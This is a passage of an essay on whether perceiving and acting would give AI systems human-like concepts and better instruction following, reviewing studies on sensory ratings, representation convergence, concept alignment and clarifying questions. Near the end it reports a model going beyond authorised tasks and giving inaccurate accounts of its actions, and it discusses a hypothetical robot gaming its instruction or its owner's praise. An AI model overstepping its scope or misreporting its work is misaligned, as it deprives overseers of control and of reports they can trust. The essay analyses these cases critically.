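*Words that make SENSE* (Gupta, Mintz and Thomason, 2026) made similar predictions for 34,110 English words and phrases and seemed to find the opposite, with taste and smell the easiest to predict. The two results are compatible because the studies measured success differently. Gupta and colleagues measured average error. Most words have nothing to do with taste, and over 80% of the Chinese words got a rating below 1, so a formula that predicts a very low rating for nearly every word will make small errors on average.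 The same formula can still be poor at predicting whether "kettle" has more to do with taste than "curtain", and a correlation of rankings depends on such differences.

Both studies needed human ratings to fit the formulas that relate patterns in the vectors to taste. The vectors already contained the information, but finding it required judgments from people who had tasted things. Their ratings served the same purpose as the short bilingual text that made Armstrong's encyclopaedia in Linear A readable.

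Researchers can also train a language model directly on the ratings. Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?* by fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini, which means training it further on a narrower set of examples. Before fine-tuning, the distances in its English ratings correlated with people's at 0.19. Fine-tuning on English ratings raised the correlation to 0.72. Fine-tuning on Dutch ratings instead raised it to 0.58 on the English test.

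The model may have improved because it already had the information and learned to express it on a scale, or because it learned something new from the ratings. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, yet they also improved the model's distances for bodily actions, from 0.11 to 0.35. That favours the first explanation but doesn't settle it, because touch and hand action tend to go together, so a model could infer one from the other. The improvement also depended on the training task, since the model's ratings hardly improved when Wu and colleagues taught it similar material as questions and answers.

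GPT-4o-mini is a vision-language model, yet before fine-tuning, its ratings of how strongly words relate to sight had a slight negative correlation with people's (−0.08). A model trained on millions of pictures can evidently still rate words poorly for sight, so poor ratings are weak evidence that a model lacks sensory experience.

### Having information and using it

Ratings test whether a model can supply information on request, but not whether it would use that information unprompted, because the question names the relevant quality. An instruction to fetch a pan that has just come out of the oven, for example, would not mention heat. A cook who took the pan out knows that the handle is hot and would say so if asked, but a minute later he may grab it anyway.

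Chlapanis and colleagues tested what models produce without such a hint. They repeated, with models, an experiment in which people had listed whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. For "art", a person might think of a colourful painting, a favourite concert or a feeling of awe. The researchers sorted the answers into sensorimotor experience, inner states and emotions, social matters, and mere verbal associations. They calculated the share of answers in each category for every noun and correlated the models' shares with people's.

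The best of the 21 models had an average correlation of about 0.37 with people's responses, while two panels of people would correlate with each other at about 0.97. The models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. They mentioned sensorimotor experience about as often as people, but for different words. Larger models were no better, and the models resembled one another more than they resembled people. A second experiment with other words and categories gave similar results, with a best score of 0.36 against a human level of 0.91.

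Parts of this comparison favour people. The human answers in the first experiment came from German speakers, whereas the models saw English translations, although the second experiment makes it unlikely that translation explains the whole gap. The human level also measures agreement between two groups' averages. One person's list would match a group's average less well, and repeated answers from one model are more like one person's lists than a group's. However, increasing the number of runs to 100 for one small model raised its score only from 0.31 to 0.32.

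Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that the gap between models and people is specific to abstract concepts, but their figures suggest it is wider. The models did better on concrete words, with correlations between 0.29 and 0.53, though people agreed with one another at above 0.9 on those words too. If the models struggled only because abstract words like "justice" name nothing we can see or touch, they should have come much closer to human agreement on words for ordinary objects.

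The researchers also looked for the missing information inside two versions of Google's Gemma 3. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks a model's activations into many separate patterns, most of them inactive at any given moment. For most of the qualities, they found a pattern whose strength correlated with people's ratings at 0.6 to 0.8. They found such patterns even for the senses, where the smaller version's own ratings were useless. Picking the best match from many candidates inflates the correlations, but when the researchers strengthened a pattern, what the model wrote also changed. For example, strengthening the social pattern raised the share of social answers by about 15 percentage points.

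So the models contain more information about feeling and perception than they produce unprompted. This differs from people, but its effect on instructions is uncertain. A model that lists synonyms for "justice" where a person would mention anger may still correctly interpret a complaint about an unjust fine. The experiment tests associations with isolated words, whereas a request usually comes with a situation that makes some associations much more relevant than others.

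### The Platonic representation hypothesis

All these comparisons depend on human ratings or lists, but other research compares text-only models directly with models trained only on images. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024 that as such networks grow larger and learn from more data, they converge on the same representation of the world. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's idea that the things we perceive are shadows of a single underlying reality. If the hypothesis were true, premise 2 would be doubtful, because a model's concepts would depend little on whether it had learned from sentences or photographs.

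The evidence came from a nearest-neighbour test on a collection of captioned photographs. For each photograph, the test finds the ten others whose vectors are closest to it in an image model. For its caption, it finds the ten closest captions in a language model. If four of those captions belong to the ten neighbouring photographs, that photograph and its caption score 0.4. The final score is the average over the collection. The test never compares the two models' vectors directly, so it doesn't matter that they have different lengths and arrangements.

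Huh and colleagues used 1,024 image-caption pairs from Wikipedia and found that stronger language models agreed more with DINOv2, a network trained only on images, about which items were most similar. The agreement was modest in absolute terms. One small language model scored 0.135, meaning that slightly more than one in ten of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both models, whereas chance would give about 0.01.

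Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) showed in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive* that this kind of score depends partly on the prompt. They had text-only Qwen3 models continue writing from a caption, and included the continuation in each model's representation of the caption. Telling a model to imagine seeing what the caption described moved its representation closer to DINOv2's, and telling it to imagine hearing what the caption described moved the representation closer to a sound model's.

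Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without a cue, the model wrote about where the dish came from, and the caption's nearest neighbours included a Sri Lankan lizard and a cultural centre in South Korea. With the cue to see, the model described fried rice and an omelette, and the nearest neighbours were other plates of food. The cue worked only if the model then wrote something, and the effect shrank when the researchers removed the sensory words from its text. Adding random visual words to the captions reduced the agreement, so the details had to fit the scene.

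This is further evidence that models have sensory information they do not use until prompted. The practical benefit was small. Instructing a Qwen3 model to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8 to 67.1 on yes-or-no questions about pictures, which it answered from captions alone.

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) that 1,024 pairs are too few to test the hypothesis properly. A small collection may contain only one other picture of a car, so it becomes the nearest neighbour in both models. In a collection of millions, the image model's nearest neighbour can be a car photographed from the same angle and the language model's a caption naming the same make, so the two no longer match even though both are sensible.

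When Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection to 15 million pairs, agreement between the small language model and DINOv2 fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That is still far above chance, which also falls as a collection grows. But pairs of language models and pairs of image models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. Agreement between language and image models stayed steady only when the number of neighbours grew in proportion to the collection, which keeps the test coarse however large the collection gets. Language and image models share broad categories such as cars and food, but they arrange the members of each category differently.

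Captions leave out most of what is in a photograph, so the researchers tried much longer ones. Agreement rose with caption length but levelled off somewhere between 100 and 250 words. On a measure that compares the order of all the distances, as in the coffee and soap example, image and language models reached only 51% to 58% of the agreement between two image models. The trend that Huh and colleagues found also weakened. Recent language models have continued to improve on tests of reasoning and general knowledge without agreeing more closely with DINOv2.

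This counts against the strong hypothesis that all models end up with the same representation. It doesn't show which kind of model is closer to people, because the models were compared with DINOv2 and not with human observers. DINOv2 is a convenient reference for vision research, but people may group images differently. If one network groups cars by the angle of the photograph and another by make, most drivers would probably find the second more natural.

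Balestriero and LeCun (2026) are more hopeful in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*. A JEPA, or joint-embedding predictive architecture, is a network that learns to give similar vectors to two inputs that its trainers have paired. Another part of the training keeps it from giving every input the same vector. Balestriero and LeCun distinguish two kinds of pairs. "Good views" are two observations of the same scene, such as two people's captions for one photograph. "Bad views" are two altered copies or parts of a single observation, such as one caption with different words hidden.

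The paper's main theorem is that a JEPA trained on images and another trained on text will learn the same representation apart from a rotation, provided that their training pairs relate the same scenes in the same way. The difference is like that between two accurate maps of a city, one with north at the top and the other with east. The proof rewrites each network's training problem in terms of scenes rather than pixels or words, which makes the two problems identical, so they have the same solutions.

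The proof needs strong assumptions, however. Each picture or sentence must identify its scene completely, but a real caption such as "a dog on a beach" fits many photographs. Training must also find the best possible solution, and that solution must be unique apart from rotation. A second theorem limits how far apart the representations can be when the two networks' pairs relate scenes differently, but the limit may be large in practice.

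On this account, ordinary language models learn from bad views because they learn to match the beginning of a document with its continuation. Balestriero and LeCun compared good and bad views by training networks on the texts that accompany web images. A network trained on good views needed 21.6 million training samples to agree with DINOv2 as well as a next-word predictor did after 900 million. With more training, a network with 109 million parameters scored 0.184, while a language model with 72 billion scored 0.154.

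Those scores come from the same collection of 1,024 pairs that Koepke and colleagues consider too coarse, so they do not show that the fine structure matches. The good views also contain information that ordinary text lacks, because pairing two captions requires knowing that they describe the same photograph. The network therefore benefits from people having seen the photograph, without receiving the photograph itself.

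The rotation can still be useful. Balestriero and LeCun fitted a single map of this kind between image models and a language model, and together they could caption photographs. They also tried to find the rotation without any matched pictures and captions, using only the shape of each collection of vectors. With 100 possible labels for each picture, the correct one was among the top five guesses 64% of the time, compared with 56% for the best published result with a language model. This is good evidence that the broad arrangement of categories is similar enough to translate, though a translation that often matches a picture to the word "dog" could still lose the differences between one dog and another.

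### Whether pictures improve word meanings

The most direct experiments give pictures to one model but not another, then compare how well the two handle words. Sandro Pezzelle and two colleagues found in 2021 that training on images as well as text brought models closer to human judgments about pairs of concrete words, but did little for abstract ones. Chengxu Zhuang, Evelina Fedorenko and Jacob Andreas found that pictures helped models learn words mainly when they had little text to learn from, and that information from the surrounding words sometimes cancelled out the benefit.

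The BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on no more words than a child might hear, added a track in 2024 for models that learn from both text and images. Entrants could use up to 100 million words, and the organisers supplied a collection in which half of the text came with pictures. None of the entries in this track did better than the organisers' baseline models. Nobody in the competition had found a better way of using the pictures than the baselines did, but pictures may still be useful to a learner with little text.

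Wai Keen Vong and colleagues at New York University asked in 2024 how much a neural network could learn from one child's experience. They used 61 hours of video from a camera that a boy wore on his head at intervals between the ages of 6 and 25 months, along with transcripts of what people said to him. The network learned to match video frames with the words spoken at the time. Given a word and four pictures, it chose the right picture about 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

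The network managed this without any inborn knowledge of language, which suggests that a learner can connect the word "ball" to balls through a simple form of association. The network took no actions itself, but the boy's actions helped determine what was in the recordings it learned from. He turned his head toward things that interested him and picked them up, and the people around him talked about what he was doing.

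A model trained on pictures may also not use visual information as people do when it processes text. Cameron Jones, Benjamin Bergen and Sean Trott tested this in 2024 with materials from experiments on mental simulation in human readers. A sentence about an egg in a frying pan implies a different shape from one about an egg in its carton, although neither mentions shape. Several vision-language models matched such sentences with the right pictures when the implied detail was shape or colour. They did not do so reliably for size or orientation, or for loudness when the researchers used sounds. Even where the models succeeded, their scores did not fully explain how people responded to the same sentences and pictures.

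This is mixed evidence for the grounding argument. Pictures supply some of the unspoken detail that a listener needs, but a model can be trained on an enormous number of photographs and still get wrong whether a nail hammered into a wall should be horizontal. Anyone who has hammered a nail into a wall knows the answer, though it is hard to say whether they learned it from hammering or from seeing nails in walls.

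### What action might add

The leading models of 2026 take images as well as text, so the question of what pictures add to words is mostly settled in practice, but it is still unclear what physical action would add to both. At first sight, the ratings collected by Chlapanis and colleagues suggest it would add a good deal. Gemini 3.1 Pro's ratings of how much a word has to do with the senses correlated with people's at 0.88, but its ratings of how much a word has to do with one's own movement correlated at only 0.12. For Claude Opus 4.6, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.39. Larger models were often worse on movement than smaller ones from the same family.

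However, the scores for movement ranged from −0.06 for one version of Gemini to 0.69 for a medium-sized Gemma. None of the 21 models was a robot controller, so differences in bodily experience cannot explain this spread. The score is also based on a single question, which some models may have understood differently. For example, it isn't obvious whether "car" has to do with one's own movement, since a car moves its driver while the driver sits still.

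Balestriero and LeCun give a more specific reason why acting might matter. The caption "a cup on a table" is equally true from every side, so a network that learns only what pictures and captions have in common will leave out the camera's position. A robot reaching for the cup needs that position exactly. Their theorem does not cover networks that predict the results of actions, so it leaves open whether tracking details like this changes what "cup" means to a system or only helps its gripper reach the handle. Engineers could help settle the question by comparing systems trained on the same text and pictures, where only some of the systems have also been trained to pick up the cup.

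## What it takes for an instruction to be understood

Premise 3 claims that a system does the wrong thing because its concepts differ from a person's, but the concepts may differ without causing the mistake. One way to test the claim is to work out how a system could fail to carry out a single request. Suppose a parent takes a frying pan off the heat and tells a household robot, "Put the hot pan where the child can't reach it."

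### Five ways to get it wrong

| Failure | What happens in the kitchen | Could sensorimotor learning fix it? |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong object | The robot moves a cold saucepan and leaves the hot pan where it was | Often |
| Different boundary for "reach" | The robot leaves the pan on a worktop above the child's head, with the handle sticking out | Partly, if the robot learns about the child's body as well as its own |
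| Unstated preference | The robot puts the pan at the back of a plastic worktop, which melts | It could teach the robot that plastic melts, but not what the owner would mind |
| No question when unsure | Two places seem equally good, and the robot picks one without asking | No |
| No compliance | The robot has the right information about the request and does something else | No |

Finding the right object can be hard because people identify things in many ways. *Challenges in Grounding Language in the Real World* (Lindes and Skiker, 2025) lists seven kinds of information a speaker may use. "Hot pan" uses two of them, a physical property and a category. The parent could also have pointed, said where the pan was, called it the egg pan, or just said "it" after complaining about the heat. Three people who watched the same video of a simulated robot preparing a potato described its knife differently.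 One mentioned the yellow handle, another said the knife lay between a lettuce and an apple, and the third wrote only "the knife". Perception helps with colour, position and heat, and a robot with a thermal camera could find the hot pan more safely than the parent could. But the robot would need to know the household's habits to find the egg pan, and remember the conversation to interpret "it".

The boundary of "reach" fits premise 3 best. The parent and the robot both use the word competently and might agree about the floor and the top shelf, but disagree about cases in between, such as the worktop. The parent means anywhere the child could get hold of the pan, including by climbing or tugging at the handle. The robot might only compare the height of the surface with the height of the child's raised hand.

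Two people with identical concepts can still have different preferences. Lindes and Skiker point out that "cook an egg" could mean boiled, scrambled, fried or poached. A chef who has cooked thousands of eggs still has to ask a new guest which they want. A robot might learn from experience or a manual that a hot pan ruins plastic, but it couldn't learn from either whether its owner would rather risk damaging the worktop or have a greasy pan among the clean plates.

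Asking and complying depend even less on what a word means to the robot. It could have a perfect concept of reach and still choose between two shelves at random when the parent would have preferred to be asked.

### Concept alignment

The strongest case for premise 3 comes from research on concept alignment. *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2024) argues that researchers must align an AI's concepts with people's before they can align its values. People care about things as they understand them, so a system whose concepts differ from a person's could share that person's values and still act against those values. Young children, for example, often think that a tall, thin glass holds more juice than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each. A child and an adult could both want to share the juice fairly but disagree about whether a particular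 split was fair.

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, put part of this argument into mathematical form. They used inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring what someone wants from what they do. An observer watches a person's path, written ζ, and considers various reward functions R, each of which says how much the person values each outcome. Bayes's rule then gives the probability of each:

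P(R | ζ) = P(ζ | R) × P(R) / P(ζ)

To work out how likely a person with certain values is to take a given path, an observer has to assume something about how that person thinks the world works. Standard methods assume that people plan with a correct understanding of the world.

Rane and colleagues illustrate the danger with Alice, who wants coffee and prefers a family bakery to a fast-food restaurant. Sometimes the bakery is inside a courtyard that she can enter only through an unlocked building. If she doesn't know the building is unlocked, she goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

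Some made-up numbers show how large the mistake can be. Suppose the observer watches three trips. On one, the bakery is open to the street and Alice goes there. On the other two, it is in the courtyard and she goes to the fast-food restaurant. The observer starts with even odds on which place she prefers, and people choose their preferred place 95% of the time when they think they can get to both. If Alice knows about the building, the probability of these three choices is 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05, or about 0.002, if she prefers the bakery, and 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95, or about 0.045, if she prefers the restaurant. On that assumption, the observer is now 95% sure that she prefers the restaurant.

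A more careful observer gives a 50% chance that Alice doesn't know about the building. If she doesn't, she had no real choice on two of the trips, so only the third is informative. She would then make these three choices with probability 0.95 if she prefers the bakery and 0.05 if she prefers the restaurant. Averaging over whether she knows gives about 0.476 for the bakery and 0.048 for the restaurant. From the same three trips, this observer is 91% sure that Alice prefers the bakery.

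Rane and colleagues call a person's simplified picture of a situation a construal. Their method infers a person's construal and values together. They tested it in simulated mazes where some walkers did not realise that light blue squares were shortcuts. One walker could reach the preferred goal in only one of three mazes. The standard method inferred the wrong preference for this walker with high confidence, while the joint method inferred the right one. The researchers also showed the paths to 100 people, whose judgments of what the walkers wanted were much closer to the joint method's than to the standard method's.

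They also give an upper limit of γRd/(1 − γ)² on how much the results of the two methods can differ, where R is the largest reward, d measures how far the person's picture departs from the true one, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much future rewards count. Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times larger. A small misjudgment of someone's picture could therefore matter most to a system that plans far ahead, although the limit describes the worst case and the actual difference may be small.

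The result supports a weaker conclusion than premise 3 needs. The observer that interprets Alice correctly doesn't share her picture of the street, because it knows that the building is open. It succeeds by representing what she thinks, and she arguably lacks a fact rather than a concept. Similarly, a robot that notices the parent leaves hot pans on a low windowsill could conclude that the parent doesn't mind, or it could consider that the parent hasn't yet seen the child push a stool to the window. To interpret the parent's behavior correctly, the robot needs a good model of the parent, whose picture of the kitchen is wrong.

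### Would a body give a robot our concepts?

Proponents of grounding expect perception and action to bring a machine's concepts closer to ours. Rane and colleagues retell a thought experiment by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine that gives a reason to doubt this. A linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit in the grass. The word could mean "rabbit", but it could also mean a brief stage in a rabbit's life or a still-attached part of a rabbit. Whenever one of these is present, so are the others, so the linguist cannot work out which one the word means just by seeing the rabbit, however often the speaker points.

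People understand each other anyway, partly because they tend to make similar guesses about what words mean. Psychologists have found that young children usually take a new word to name a whole object rather than a part of it. A robot may guess differently. If its owner says "out of reach" while putting things on top of the fridge, on a high shelf and on a wardrobe, the phrase could mean "where the child can't get it" or just "high up". The robot could tell which was meant only by hearing whether the owner used the phrase for a low cupboard with a lock, or a high shelf beside a ladder.

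Rane and colleagues think grounding helps. They argue that two people can talk about apples because both have seen and eaten them, even if one pictures a red apple and the other a green one. But they add that grounding often fails to give people the same understanding of complex concepts such as love or democracy, and that people also adjust to each other through conversation. One of their examples shows that sensors are not enough. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a woman crossing a road in Arizona away from any crosswalk. The car's cameras, radar and laser sensors gave it ample information about the road, but its designers had not allowed for pedestrians who cross in such places.

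In the late 1990s, the computer scientist Luc Steels studied how robots might arrive at shared meanings by themselves. In his Talking Heads experiment, software agents took turns controlling cameras that faced a whiteboard with coloured shapes. One agent chose a shape and produced a word for a feature that set it apart from the others. The other agent guessed which shape the word referred to. If the guess was wrong, the first agent indicated the right shape, and both adjusted their vocabularies. Each agent built its own categories by dividing ranges of position, size and colour whenever it could not tell two shapes apart.

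The agents developed a common vocabulary, but they could succeed in the game without sharing identical categories. If the red shape was also farthest to the left, one agent could use a word to mean "red" and the other could take it to mean "left", and they would still pick the same shape. If the red shape were on the right, they would pick different shapes.

*Successful Misunderstandings* (Kondylidis, Yaman and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a difference can last indefinitely. In its simulation, one agent sees a red or green light and sends a made-up word to another agent, which opens or closes a switch. The agents take turns in each role. They share a reward when the action suits the light, but neither sees what the other sees or does. The researchers chose this extreme setup to represent partners who perceive the world very differently, such as people and machines.

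Suppose red calls for opening the switch and green for closing it. Agent A sends "ba" for red, and agent B opens the switch when it receives "ba". When they change roles, B sends "ba" for green, and A closes the switch when it receives "ba". Every round succeeds, even though A uses "ba" for red and B uses it for green.

After 10,000 rounds, pairs of agents earned nearly the maximum reward, but the receiver responded to a word as the sender would have in only 49% of rounds. About 40% of the pairs used their words in the same way almost all the time, and another 40% used them in opposite ways. When a third agent joined a pair, one partner could use "ba" for red and the other for green. After another 10,000 rounds, these groups still got about one response in ten wrong on average. In groups that began with three agents, all of which interacted with one another, receivers responded as the sender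 would have 98% of the time, and a fourth agent could join easily.

A parent and a robot who share a kitchen should do better than these agents because they can see the results of what they say. Still, the robot could put pans on a high shelf for years without anyone noticing that it takes "out of reach" to mean "high up", because the two coincide in that house. If the simulation is a guide, a babysitter or a grandparent is most likely to expose the difference, because they use the phrase in situations where the two meanings call for different actions.

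A robot's own experience might mislead it about what a child can reach. By acting, it learns what its own arm can get hold of. A wheeled robot with a long arm can take a pan from a shelf that a toddler can't reach, but it can't climb on a chair as a toddler can. Its steel gripper can also hold a pan that would burn a hand. Text-trained models often differ most from people in their ratings of bodily action, and learning from such a body could make that difference larger or smaller. Adults have bodies much more like the child's, but they too learn what a particular child can reach mainly by watching. A robot could watch too, or it could read the safety advice that people write for new parents. For this instruction, it needs to predict the child's movements, and having moved its own arm is only one thing that might help.

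### Asking and checking

People seldom need identical concepts, because they can find out when they have misunderstood each other. In Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan's 1991 account, a speaker presents something, and the listener gives evidence of having understood it, such as a nod, a relevant reply or the right action. If the evidence is missing or wrong, they try again until both believe that the listener has understood well enough for their current purpose. An instruction about a hot pan near a child therefore needs more checking than one about a spoon. Clark and Brennan also argued that people try to keep their combined effort low. A speaker can give a short, vague instruction because it often takes less effort for the listener to ask a question than for the speaker to foresee every difficulty.

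This is how communicative grounding works, and it helps explain why people leave so much unsaid. Speakers count on listeners to ask about missing details as well as fill them in from shared experience. A robot's body helps with this regardless of how the robot learned its words, because people can see it move. A parent who sees it carrying the pan toward the plastic worktop can stop it.

Language models have been poor at their side of this work. In *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations*, Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues (2023) took 300 human conversations in which one person was teaching, persuading or emotionally supporting another. They had language models write that person's messages instead, given the same conversation so far. On average, the models' messages were 77.5% less likely than the human ones to ask for clarification, ask a follow-up question or acknowledge what the other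 person said. English teachers asked for clarification in about 3.8% of their messages, compared with 0.6% for GPT-3.5.

The researchers traced some of this to preference training, in which a model learns to produce the answers that people rate more highly. Judged on its own, an answer that asks a question may look less helpful than one that gets on with the task. Getting a model to ask at the right moments is harder than getting it to ask more often. Prompting GPT-3.5 to do better in the emotional support conversations raised the share of its messages with follow-up questions from 11% to 42%, but human supporters asked them in only 28% of theirs.

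Real conversations show a similar pattern. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) examined logs from ChatGPT and Bing Chat. The models asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their messages, while users did so in 6% of theirs. People who played the assistant in a separate set of conversations clarified just as rarely as the models, so the 2% rate is not obviously too low by itself. But corrections made up only 3% of users' messages to the human assistants, compared with 18% of users' messages to the chatbots. Misunderstandings also tended to persist. In the ChatGPT logs, a user's message had a 12% chance of dealing with a misunderstanding at the start of a conversation, and a 30% chance if the message before it had done so.

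The chatbots often gave more than the user had requested instead of asking for clarification. They did this in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for human assistants. This is a reasonable way to deal with uncertainty in writing tasks, because someone who gets three versions of a cover letter can choose one and ignore the others. But a robot that is unsure where to put a pan has to either pick one place or ask.

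Shaikh and colleagues also built a test called RIFTS from 1,740 requests people had sent to chatbots. Some requests call for a clarifying question, some for a follow-up question and some for neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025 responded correctly 23% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. They scored 96% on requests that needed no question and about 2% on the rest. One small model reached 54% when a second network predicted which kind of question to ask and added an instruction to ask it. Current models may do better, but the weakness did not come from a general lack of ability, since the tested models included o3-mini, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length.

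The requests in RIFTS are relevant to premise 3. One user wrote only "I need to remove a heart", and others pasted in computer code without saying what they wanted done with it. However much a system knew about hearts, it couldn't tell whether the writer meant an organ, a symbol or a playing card. Missing information evidently causes many misunderstandings by itself. But we can't tell from RIFTS what share it causes, because Shaikh and colleagues deliberately picked requests that were likely to lead to trouble whatever the model replied. That method would tend to leave out clear requests that a model misreads because of an odd concept.

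Robots can decide when to ask for help by estimating their own uncertainty. In 2023, Allen Ren, Anirudha Majumdar and colleagues at Princeton and Google DeepMind presented KnowNo, a system in which a language model lists several possible next steps and gives a probability to each. One of their examples is a request to put "the bowl" in the microwave when there are two bowls, one of them metal.

KnowNo decides which probabilities are high enough using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a cutoff from past cases. If the designers want the robot to be right 85% of the time, they collect instructions for which people have marked the correct step, then find a cutoff that the correct step's probability exceeds in at least 85% of cases. For a new instruction, the robot keeps every step above the cutoff. If the cutoff is 0.2 and the model gives 0.45 to the high shelf, 0.35 to the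 locked cupboard and less than 0.1 to everywhere else, two steps remain and the robot asks which to take. If the model gives 0.9 to the high shelf, the robot goes ahead without asking.

In the team's experiments, KnowNo reached the success rates its designers had set and needed 10% to 24% less human help than other methods. In 2024, Kaiqu Liang, Zixu Zhang and Jaime Fisac reduced unnecessary questions further by having the language model first reason about which readings of an instruction were plausible and safe, guided by stored examples.

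These robots used language models trained mostly or entirely on text, so a system can ask useful questions without having learned its words by acting. However, the guarantee covers only situations like those used to set the cutoff, and it holds only on average across many instructions. If the model assigns 0.95 to the plastic worktop because it has no evidence that anyone would mind, the robot won't ask. Better knowledge of materials or of children could help a system recognise that there is something to ask about. Sensorimotor learning might therefore improve a robot's questions indirectly, though it would not give the robot a policy of asking them.

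Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, doubts that a language model can take part in this work. He argues that only people hold what is said to a standard and answer for it afterwards. When a babysitter says "I understand", the parent can later blame her for leaving the pan in the wrong place, but a machine that produces the same words has promised nothing. His argument is a good reason not to treat a model's acknowledgments as evidence that it has understood, especially since Shaikh and colleagues found that chatbots produce too many of them. The argument matters less for questions. If the robot asks "The shelf above the fridge?" and the parent says no, the pan ends up in a safer place whether or not the robot can make a promise.

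### Understanding without complying

A system that has the right information about what someone wants must still act on it. Bossens and Evers (2022), in *Trust in Language Grounding*, draw on a distinction between trusting a robot's competence and trusting its intention to pursue the team's goals without deceiving anyone. They thought that people could usually take intention for granted and that competence was the major concern. That was sensible for the robots of 2022, most of which could do little that their designers had not planned. Taking intention for granted is less safe with systems that pursue a goal through many steps they choose themselves.

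One objection to relying on grounding is that a system could interpret an instruction correctly, satisfy it, and still do something terrible. Suppose a parent tells a robot to put a pan where a child can't reach it. The robot's concept of "out of reach" matches the parent's in every ordinary kitchen, and its designers have it search for whatever action makes the child least likely to touch the pan. Locking the child in a bedroom would work better than putting the pan on any shelf, and it would still satisfy the instruction. If the robot instead judged success by whether the parent said "well done", it could do best by finding a way to get the parent to say so without doing the task.

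This is an example of Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once someone optimises for it. A learned concept works well on situations like those in its training, but a powerful search also considers situations unlike them. Experience of more kitchens would widen the range of situations the concept handles, but the search could still go outside that range.

A defender of grounding can reply that a robot that planned to lock up the child had not understood the request, because knowing what people mean includes knowing that they don't want their words taken to extremes. This is right about understanding, and a good language model could already explain why locking the child in the bedroom is a bad idea. But the explanation protects the child only if the robot uses it to choose its actions. The designers would have to make the robot aim at what the parent wants, not just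 at making the sentence true. A third possibility is that the words have little influence on the robot's movements, in which case it is neither obeying nor disobeying.

OpenAI's language model GPT-6.1 Astra may be an example of poor compliance. In September 2026 the company shelved the model, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that in internal tests the model tended to go beyond the tasks OpenAI had authorised, without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did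 worse than its predecessor at both staying within scope and reporting its actions accurately.

Some details suggest that GPT-6.1 Astra may have understood its limits and ignored them. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* relays that the model had become better at finishing complex tasks instead of stopping early, and that Jain described a difficult balance between keeping a model within its permitted scope and letting it push through obstacles. If training for persistence weakened the model's restraint, we need not suppose that it also stopped understanding what permission is.

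Test results from the earlier GPT-6 Astra give some support to this reading. OpenAI tested whether models would go beyond their authorised target when a task was difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol, an older model, did so 48% of the time without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. Models of this family could evidently grasp the idea of an authorised target. But it is unclear from the published accounts whether GPT-6.1 Astra took the same test, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

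The reports are also consistent with the model misunderstanding its instructions. Users rarely spell out everything they are authorising. Someone who asks a model to fix a broken website has not said whether it may open an account with an outside service, and the model could wrongly assume that it may. The reports most plainly describe the model going ahead without asking, which is itself a failure of communicative grounding. OpenAI does not seem to separate these possibilities either, since it cited GPT-6 Astra's perfect score on scope as evidence of better "understanding user intent".

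A simple experiment would help to show whether a model that oversteps its instructions has misread them or failed to apply them. Researchers could stop the model just before it oversteps, give a fresh copy the user's request and a description of the next action, and ask whether the user has authorised that action. If the copy wrongly answers yes, the model has misread its instructions. If it answers no, the model had the information it needed to stay within bounds but might not have used it during the task.

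## Whether learning to act improves instruction following

According to Premise 4, training a system to perceive and act removes the differences between its concepts and ours. If so, a robot that has learned by acting should follow instructions better than a comparable system that has learned only from text. The best test is an instruction the robot has never practised, because it could follow a familiar one by rote.

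### Following a new instruction at the first attempt

One of the most encouraging results comes from neuroscience. Reidar Riveland and Alexandre Pouget at the University of Geneva trained neural networks on 50 simple tasks like those in psychology laboratories. In one task, the network receives two signals from different directions and must respond toward the stronger one; in another, toward the weaker one. In each network, a ready-made language model turned a written instruction into a vector, and a second network combined this vector with simulated sensory input to produce a response.

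Riveland and Pouget trained each network on 45 of the tasks and tested it on the other five. The best design averaged 83% correct on its first attempt at a new task. Networks that received an arbitrary label for each task instead of an instruction averaged 39%, by doing what all the tasks required, such as waiting for a cue before responding. When the researchers gave a network the instruction for a different task, its performance on the new task dropped sharply, so it had been relying on the content of the instruction.

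In another test, one network worked out an unfamiliar task from feedback on its responses, then wrote a description of it for partner networks. The partners averaged 82% correct when given such descriptions, but 30% when given the first network's internal vector for the task instead. Each network represented tasks internally in its own way, but all of them had learned to respond to the same English.

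These networks recombined skills they had practised, which is much of what people do when they follow an unfamiliar instruction. But the language model stayed fixed while the second network learned the tasks, so learning to act did not change how the system represented sentences. The most successful language model had learned from text alone, including training to judge whether one sentence follows from another. A language model that had learned to match pictures with captions averaged only 68%, although it was also smaller. The experiment is good evidence for connecting language to learned skills, but it is not evidence that the language itself must come from acting.

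### Learning words and movements together

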